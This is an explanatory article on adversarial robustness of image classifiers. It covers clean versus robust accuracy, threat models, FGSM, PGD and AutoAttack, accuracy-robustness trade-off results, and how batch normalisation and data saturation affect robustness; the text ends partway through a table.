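# Why clean accuracy can hide differences in adversarial robustness, and how to report robust accuracy across attack strengths

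## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the size of an attack

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list (such as "cat", "truck" or "frog"). They are usually scored by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures they label correctly. Two classifiers with almost the same clean accuracy can perform very differently under attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, one model with 93.68% clean accuracy still labels 73.71% of the test pictures correctly when an attacker is allowed to alter them slightly, while another with 93.79% clean accuracy labels 0.26% correctly.

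Those figures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of 3,072 small numbers, which the attacker adds to the first so that a wrong class gets the highest score.

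Tiny changes to each input can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Even when ε is too small to see, the shift can be large because n is large. For a CIFAR-10 picture and an ε of 8/255, it is about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if the weights are all of equal size, it typically shifts the sum by less than twice that size. So a classifier can be steady under noise and still fail under a perturbation no larger than the noise. Neural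 networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. Their evidence was the success of a crude attack built on that assumption.

### What the attacker may change

A claim that a model is correct under attack means little without a threat model, which states which attacks count. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to cause any wrong label, though a targeted attacker wants a particular one. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Robustness figures for image classifiers mostly assume a white-box attacker, and Carlini and colleagues defend this practice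 with an old rule from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works.

The perturbation budget, written ε, measures the attacker's capability. It is the largest change that the attacker may make, and a norm is the rule for combining 3,072 separate changes into one size.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are often written as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

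The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could move one colour value by half its range, or spread the change evenly and move each value by about 2.3 levels. Moving every value by the full 8 levels has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. A budget of 1 allows one value to go from nothing to full brightness, or 255 values to move by one level each. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change, regardless of by how much, so a budget of 10 lets the attacker set ten values to anything.

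In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations dense, because they spread across the image, and ℓ0 and ℓ1 perturbations sparse. A model that resists one kind may be much weaker against the other.

None of these norms captures human perception well. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel value but nothing that a person would care about. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and poorly matched to real attackers. They defend them because the definition is exact, and because a model that fails even under these limits will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a model which withstands norm-bounded attacks will also withstand realistic ones.

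### A worst case that nobody can compute

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a test picture, $y_i$ its correct label, $f$ the model's answer and $\delta$ the perturbation. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A picture counts as wrong if even one allowed perturbation makes the model mislabel it. At ε = 0 the only allowed perturbation is zero, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

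This formula counts pictures that the model gets wrong before the attack as failures. Some papers leave them out and report retention, the share of initially correct pictures that stay correct under attack. For the first model above, retention is 78.7% and robust accuracy is 73.71%, so it matters which one a paper reports.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly because it depends on every permitted version of each picture. With 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 values, a single CIFAR-10 picture has around 10 to the power 3,780 altered versions within 8/255. Some methods avoid checking them one by one, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that exact methods do not scale to large models. The exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems in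 a reasonable time as they grow. A few hundred random samples can be enough to estimate an average, but they can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

So researchers attack the model instead, searching for a perturbation of each test picture that changes the label and counting the pictures for which the search fails. If the search succeeds, anyone can confirm the result by feeding the altered picture to the model, but a failed search may mean either that no such perturbation exists or that the search was poor. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

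The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 defence that scored 89.48% under one attack and 0.00% under another with the same norm and budget. Usually the gap is smaller. In RobustBench's own tutorial, a model scores 58.0% under a plain attack and 54.0% under a better one, a difference of two images in a sample of 50. Running the same attack for longer can also lower the score. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, saw one model's retention drop from 60.1% to 8.4% when they increased the search from 10 steps to 200.

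Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's correct prediction. For one small network on RobustBench, certified accuracy is 32.24% and accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. This range is unusually narrow. The network's designers trained it with certification in mind, and its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For models without such training, certified accuracy is often far below the true robust accuracy.

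### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Most attacks borrow the machinery of training. To train a network, one computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are, and then the gradient of that loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows how to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, takes the gradient with respect to the picture, and changes the picture so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one move:

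$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, and the sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each input value, so every value goes up or down by the full ε. This takes a single gradient computation. Against a linear two-class model, the result is the most damaging perturbation possible within an ℓ∞ budget. Against a neural network, the method relies on the assumption that the loss rises linearly up to the edge of the budget. It often works. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it produced an error rate of 89.4% in one network at an ε of 0.25.

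Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the gradient again after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a value differs from the original picture by more than ε, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to that limit. Implementations also keep the values within the valid 0-to-1 range. The search often starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluator runs it several times from different points, which are called restarts. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and, if the perturbation becomes longer than ε, shrinks it back to length ε.

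In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2 levels. A value that starts at its original level and always moves the same way reaches the limit after four steps, and the remaining steps let it turn back if the gradient changes sign. One of their networks, trained to resist attack, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. They also gave an example of how one-step tests can mislead. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. But that budget lets an attacker move every value by more than half its range, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can label a grey square correctly 70% of the time on a task of this kind.

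PGD is still in everyday use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD attacks on the image inputs of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures.

The main defence, adversarial training, uses these attacks to perturb the training inputs, generating fresh perturbations against the current weights as training goes on. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-perturbed digits equal weight in the loss, and error on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and stated the aim as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss when an attacker picks, for each input, the perturbation that maximises it. At large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training lowered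 the clean accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, but gave it 45.8% accuracy under PGD.

Later work has raised robust accuracy, largely by using larger models and training sets. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a model with a billion parameters on a billion images and reported 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

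### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD was about as good as any gradient-based attack could be. They had run it on single images from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses hardly varied. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, but not for other people's. Croce and Hein traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual training loss, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction to follow. In one case they divided all of a model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, and the same attack worked much better.

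Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. The first two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores and targets each of nine likely wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label rather than stopping at the first one inside the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per picture and no gradient. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 published models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference exceeded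 ten percentage points for 13. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and say that it is not the ultimate attack.

RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, ranks models at one budget per norm: 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues chose budgets that were already common in the literature and small enough that the true label should not change. They exclude some kinds of model, such as those that add randomness to their outputs, because standard attacks give unreliable results on them. When someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, a separate column records the lower robust accuracy. One model's figure fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20%. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues described the leaderboard as a common state-of-the-art benchmark but objected to its reliance on a single budget.

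The CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ listed 99 models in April 2026. The model in last place, a network with ordinary training and no defence, had the third-highest clean accuracy (94.78%) and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

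## Why clean accuracy fixes only the start of the robustness curve

For every test picture there is a smallest perturbation that makes the model give a wrong answer. The size of that perturbation is the picture's minimum adversarial distance, r(x). If the model gets the picture wrong without any help, r(x) is zero. An attacker with budget ε can beat the model on a picture exactly when r(x) is no larger than ε, so robust accuracy is the share of pictures whose distance is greater than ε:

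$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[r(x)>\varepsilon\big],\qquad \text{clean accuracy}=\mathrm{RA}(0)=\Pr\big[r(x)>0\big]$$

Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* to replace scores at a single budget. They plotted error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise where these fall. Robust accuracy can never increase as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Clean accuracy sets the curve's height at ε = 0, but from there the curve may stay almost level over a wide range of budgets or drop sharply right away.

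The decision boundary is the set of points where the model's answer changes from one class to another. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs on the correct side of this boundary, regardless of how close they are to it. If the boundary were bent to pass very close to every test image without crossing any of them, clean accuracy would stay the same, but robust accuracy would drop to nearly zero at a tiny perturbation budget. Inspecting the network's internal representations of clean inputs doesn't solve this problem. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, studied a training method that makes a network's representations of each class more compact, and constructed a counterexample showing that tidy representations of clean inputs cannot guarantee robustness. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the networks trained with this method had almost no accuracy left.

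For a linear classifier, the distance has an exact formula. Let the score be $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with its sign deciding between two classes. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The answer flips once that shift is as large as the score. For a correctly classified input,

$$r(x)=\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_1}$$

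For an ℓ2 budget the divisor is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and for an ℓ1 budget it is the largest absolute weight. The divisor is called the dual norm, and it is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a score of 2 means a distance of 0.2 if the absolute weights add up to 10, and 0.02 if they add up to 100. A large score is not evidence of a large distance, because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary.

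### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) introduces a small classification problem for which one can work out the whole robustness curve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. It also has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.

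One classifier ignores the strong feature, averages the weak ones and predicts the sign of the average. The average has mean ηy and variance 1/d, since averaging d independent numbers divides the variance by d. The classifier's clean accuracy is the probability that the average has the same sign as y, which is Φ(η√d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Each weak feature has weight 1/d, so the absolute weights add up to 1 and the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is simply the size of the average. The attacker pushes every feature by ε towards the wrong label, and the average moves by exactly ε. The input survives if the average was more than ε on the correct side, so

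$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\Phi\big(\sqrt{d}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)\big)$$

If η = 3/√d, clean accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.87%, for every d. The rest of the curve depends strongly on d, because robust accuracy falls to 50% at ε = η, which is 0.3 for 100 features and 0.03 for 10,000.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | Robust accuracy, d = 100 | Robust accuracy, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| 0.01 | 99.81% | 97.72% |
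| 0.03 | 99.65% | 50.00% |
| 0.05 | 99.38% | 2.28% |
| 0.1 | 97.72% | 0.00% |
| 0.3 | 50.00% | 0.00% |

A single feature predicts the label correctly 61.8% of the time when there are 100 features, but only 51.2% of the time when there are 10,000, which makes it nearly useless alone. The classifier with 10,000 features reaches 99.87% accuracy only by combining them, and combining them does not weaken the attacker's perturbations at all.

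The two columns describe different problems, but the same thing can happen to two classifiers on one problem. Suppose that d is 10,000 and the strong feature matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that reads only the strong feature has the same clean accuracy as the one that averages the weak features. An attacker has to move a value of 1 past zero to change the strong-feature classifier's answer, so that classifier's accuracy stays at 99.87% for every budget below 1. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 2.28% at a budget of only 0.05.

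### Two tasks with perfect classifiers

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made this point in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* with classifiers that never err on clean inputs. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 1/2, and in the other, on whether the sum of the numbers exceeds d/2. The classifier for each task uses the correct rule, so it labels every clean input correctly.

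An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can move every number by up to ε. In the first-number task, the attack works only if the first number lies within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε. In the sum task, moving every number by ε shifts the average by ε, so the attack works whenever the average lies within ε of 1/2. With many numbers (large d), the average is nearly always that close, and Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²).

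For a CIFAR-10-sized input (d = 3,072) and ε = 8/255, the robust error is 6.3% in the first-number task and at least 91.7% in the sum task. The 91.7% bound is loose because the proof uses a variance of 1/4 for each number, but a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12. With the correct variance, the same argument gives a lower bound of 97.2%. A normal approximation puts the true robust error near 100%, with only about two inputs in a billion still classified correctly under attack.

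Ding and colleagues also explain why robust accuracy can change when clean accuracy doesn't. Scrambling the inputs by any reversible rule leaves the best achievable clean accuracy the same, since a classifier can undo the scrambling first. But scrambling can change the distances between inputs, so the robustness of the best classifier can change completely. They then found a similar sensitivity in networks trained on altered versions of real pictures.

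### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

In these examples, high clean accuracy is compatible with either good or bad robustness. Tsipras and colleagues went further and proved that, for their invented data, high clean accuracy rules good robustness out. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker whose budget is at least 2η. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

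Weak features average +η for one label and −η for the other, so an attacker who can move each by 2η can make them look exactly as if they came from the wrong label. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must overrule it in at least four-fifths of those cases. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are misleading on 95% of inputs. These inputs look the same to the classifier as the clean ones on which the strong feature was wrong, so it overrules the strong feature on at least four-fifths of them and gets them wrong. The inputs it still gets right in this group make up at most 19% of all inputs. To gain on the remaining 5%, it would have to make mistakes on clean inputs that it now gets right, and it would lose more accuracy than it gained.

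The theorem holds even with unlimited data, and it covers every possible classifier because its proof places no restriction on the classifier's form. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe it more narrowly, as a result about linear classifiers. The proof does assume that the strong feature is imperfect (p below 1), that the remaining evidence is spread over features the attacker can reverse, and that the budget is at least twice the weak signal. Whether photographs meet these conditions is an empirical question.

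Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness are not inherently in conflict, because pictures of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to achieve both. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, while the usual attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. In three other datasets, the smallest distance was also at least three times the usual budget after they removed a few duplicates and badly corrupted pictures.

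If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and gives the same answer after any perturbation smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. This works because a picture moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from all the others. For CIFAR-10, half the measured separation is 0.106, or 27/255, so the classes are far enough apart, on the pictures measured, for a perfect classifier to exist at 8/255. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, by contrast, the classes overlap because normal distributions have unlimited tails.

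This is a good argument against treating the conflict as unavoidable, but it has gaps. The theorem covers all possible pictures, but Yang and colleagues measured only those in the datasets, as they acknowledge. The ideal classifier also requires knowledge of every possible member of each class. If only a training set is available, a new picture of a cat may well be closer to some stored dog than to any stored cat.

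The change needed to make a person misread a picture may also be much smaller than the distance to the nearest picture of another class in the dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people failed to classify many of the attacked pictures that a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy misclassified. If an attack leaves a picture that people can't classify, perfect robust accuracy at that budget is the wrong goal, however far apart the original pictures are.

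Morris and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. For two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity, they compare the boundary of the best possible classifier for clean inputs with that of the best possible classifier under attack. The two boundaries lie within a constant times ε of each other if the clean boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. But the constant typically grows with the number of input dimensions, d, and their guarantee for finite data requires a number of samples that grows like 1/ε raised to a power of at least 1.5d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that number has almost 7,000 digits. That many samples would be sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem offers little practical reassurance at that scale.

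In practice, making a network robust still lowers its clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 93.81% clean accuracy and 0% under a 10-step PGD attack. Their most robust network scored 84.69% clean and 52.32% under attack. It used TRADES, a relative of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's output near each training picture, together with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They attribute the trade-off to the training methods, and point out that robust networks do far better on training pictures than on new ones. With standard adversarial training, the gap in accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when training takes those features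 away.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on how much robustness the model is trained for. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for a ResNet-50, a common network design, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training at the smallest of four budgets barely changed clean accuracy (79.28%, against 79.00% with ordinary training) and raised accuracy under attack from 45.92% to 73.60%. At the largest budget, twelve times the smallest, clean accuracy fell to 69.88%.

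*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated how much clean accuracy was lost by all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These averages are approximate because about half the comparisons use a related design, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy.

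The conflict between clean and robust accuracy has been proved for one synthetic dataset and persists with current training methods, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for photographs. This dispute matters less for interpreting a clean accuracy figure, because even where the theorem applies, it only sets an upper limit on robust accuracy. At p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy may have a robust accuracy as high as 76% or as low as zero.

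### When clean accuracy does carry information

Clean accuracy limits robust accuracy at every attack budget, so a model that labels 60% of unaltered pictures correctly cannot have a robust accuracy of 61% at any budget. Beyond setting this limit, clean accuracy can be a useful guide to robustness only if the two are correlated, positively or negatively, across the models being compared.

An early and influential comparison seemed to find that they oppose each other. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet models, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make each model give a randomly chosen wrong label. They found that the average size of this perturbation fell in a straight line with the logarithm of the clean error:

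$$\text{average } \ell_\infty \text{ distance}=\big[2.9\,\ln(1-\text{clean accuracy})+6.2\big]\times 10^{-2}$$

By this formula, halving the error reduces the distance by about 0.02. The formula gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% clean accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%.

But Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 models, the ones on the Pareto frontier, which no other model beat on both accuracy and robustness. Of any two models on such a frontier, the more accurate one is always less robust, because otherwise it would beat the other on both measures. Choosing these models therefore guaranteed that the line would slope downwards, and the fit added only its shape. The line is a poor guide to the robustness of the other models. MobileNet-0.50, a small network for phones, had 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, but it was among the most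 vulnerable of the 18 models, while AlexNet was the most robust. Su and colleagues concluded that a model's architecture matters more to its robustness than its size does.

A larger, more recent comparison found a weak link in the other direction. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 ImageNet models at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Their closest measure to clean accuracy was an average score on engineering benchmarks, which include distorted and unfamiliar pictures. This score explained at most 27% of the variation in robust accuracy, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant at the largest budget.

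The strongest correlation comes from models that share a training recipe. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers 6,466 small network architectures, each trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD was 0.985, where 1 means identical orders. In an earlier benchmark by Jung and colleagues, who used ordinary training, it was only 0.322. A likely reason is that adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, rewards distance from the decision boundary, so an architecture that learns well gains on both measures. Much of the 0.985 correlation comes from the poor architectures, which do badly on both. The two orders differ more near the top of the ranking, where anyone choosing a model would look.

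When training recipes differ, clean accuracy is a weak guide to robust accuracy, even among models built to be robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for a set of RobustBench's ImageNet models on the same 1,000 pictures. Five of them have clean accuracies between 74.5% and 75.3%, but their accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 are 38.8%, 43.1%, 47.0%, 49.6% and 53.6%. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of each figure is about 1.6 percentage points, far too small to explain a spread of almost 15 points.

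## Experiments where clean accuracy barely moves and robustness does

The ImageNet models with clean accuracies near 75% differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show what makes one more robust than another. Other researchers have changed one factor, such as a common type of network layer, the contrast of the pictures, or the number of dimensions in which a network stores its classes, and kept the rest as constant as they could. In their clearest comparisons, robust accuracy changes by 13 to 17 percentage points while clean accuracy changes by less than one point.

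### Batch normalisation

Developers usually train image networks on small batches of pictures. Batch normalisation is a step inside the network that rescales each unit's value by comparing it with the same unit's values for the other pictures in the batch:

$$\tilde h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

Here $h$ is the unit's value for one picture, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its mean and variance over the batch, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. This step speeds up training, makes it less sensitive to its settings, and often raises clean accuracy a little.

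*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without batch normalisation. The simplest test used VGG8, a plain eight-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Both versions trained for 150 epochs at the same learning rate. Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by less than a percentage point and cut accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack by 17 points. The same thing happened on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and with pretrained ImageNet networks.

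| Data and network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 (top five) | 88.6% → 89.8% | 37.1% → 26.1% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 (top five) | 90.9% → 91.8% | 34.2% → 24.5% |

The ImageNet rows count an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest scores. When only the highest score counts, the loss under attack was between 2.4 and 4.2 points. Chance does not plausibly explain the CIFAR-10 result, since the standard errors for VGG8 under attack were only 0.3 and 0.6 points.

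Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy in every row, so no pair has exactly the same clean accuracy. A later experiment in the same paper, with longer training, includes two networks that almost do. An 11-layer network without batch normalisation had 90.4% clean accuracy and 53.7% under attack, while an 8-layer network with it had 90.5% and 40.6%. These two also differ in depth and learning rate. Without batch normalisation, going from 8 to 13 layers raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.7% and lowered accuracy under attack from 55.6% to 40.3%. The 13-layer network was slightly less robust than an 11-layer network with batch normalisation, which scored 43.8% under attack.

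The absolute figures need some care. Galloway and colleagues used one budget per norm and 20 PGD steps, and they warn that this was "not intended as a formal security evaluation". Their ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.03, which is close to 8/255. An undefended network normally has close to 0% accuracy at 8/255, but theirs kept between 14.9% and 52.9%. This is probably because they had rescaled the images to a variance of 1, so their budget of 0.03 was only about 2/255 on the usual scale.

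The ℓ2 attack was clearly too weak. Its budget was 0.03 times the square root of the number of input dimensions, which is large enough to include every perturbation the ℓ∞ attack allows, so true robust accuracy under the ℓ2 budget can't be higher than under the ℓ∞ budget. But the batch-normalised VGG8 scored 59.7% under the ℓ2 attack and 35.7% under the ℓ∞ attack, so the ℓ2 attack must have missed a working perturbation for at least 24% of the pictures.

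A weak attack could exaggerate the difference between two networks if it suited one of them better. Random noise offers a partial check, because it involves no search. With noise added to CIFAR-10 images, VGG8 was 79% accurate without batch normalisation and 73% accurate with it, and the gap on SVHN was similar. On ImageNet, batch normalisation helped against noise in some networks, so the check supports the finding only for the smaller images. Galloway and colleagues also tried attacks on ImageNet that didn't use the target network's gradients, and report that the results were consistent with the white-box ones.

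They suggested that batch normalisation reduces robustness by making it harder for the network to preserve the distances between inputs. It makes each picture's representation depend on the other pictures in the batch, and it erases differences in the average size and spread of the values.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, produced evidence against the first half of that explanation. They tested three alternatives (instance, layer and group normalisation) that compute their averages within a single picture, so that no mixing between pictures can occur. They trained seven combinations of network and dataset with each method, and in all 28 cases the normalised network was less robust than the one without normalisation. The attack was PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. These are the results for VGG16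 on CIFAR-10:

| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 34.0% |
| Batch | 93.7% | 28.6% |
| Layer | 92.5% | 28.9% |
| Group | 92.8% | 26.7% |
| Instance | 90.7% | 13.4% |

Instance normalisation lowered both figures, so the loss of robustness isn't always the price of a gain in accuracy.

Benz and colleagues explain the pattern using features, which are quantities computed from the picture that correlate with the label. A feature is robust if the correlation holds under the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. They argue that normalisation makes non-robust features easier to learn, which raises clean accuracy and gives the attacker more to exploit. The averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' invented data is an extreme case, since it relies entirely on weak features that a small perturbation can reverse.

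To test this, they computed the gradient of the loss at a picture and at a slightly noisy copy, and measured how closely the directions of the two gradients matched. The similarity was lower with batch normalisation throughout ordinary training, which is good evidence that normalisation makes the loss less linear around each picture. It is an interpretation to say this reflects a larger share of non-robust features, because the measurement doesn't identify any such features. With adversarial training, batch normalisation had little effect on this measure, so the finding may matter little for the defended models on RobustBench.

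### Pictures with the same meaning

Changing the data can have as large an effect as changing the network. Ding and colleagues tested this by increasing the saturation of CIFAR-10, which in their usage means pushing every colour value away from the middle of its range and towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat x=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}+\tfrac12$$

At level p = 2 the formula returns the original picture, and at p = ∞ every pixel value becomes 0 or 1. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. People can still recognise the pictures at level 16, although they look harsh.

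At each saturation level, Ding and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, one normally and one adversarially, and tested them on images with that saturation. The attack was PGD with 10 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
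| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
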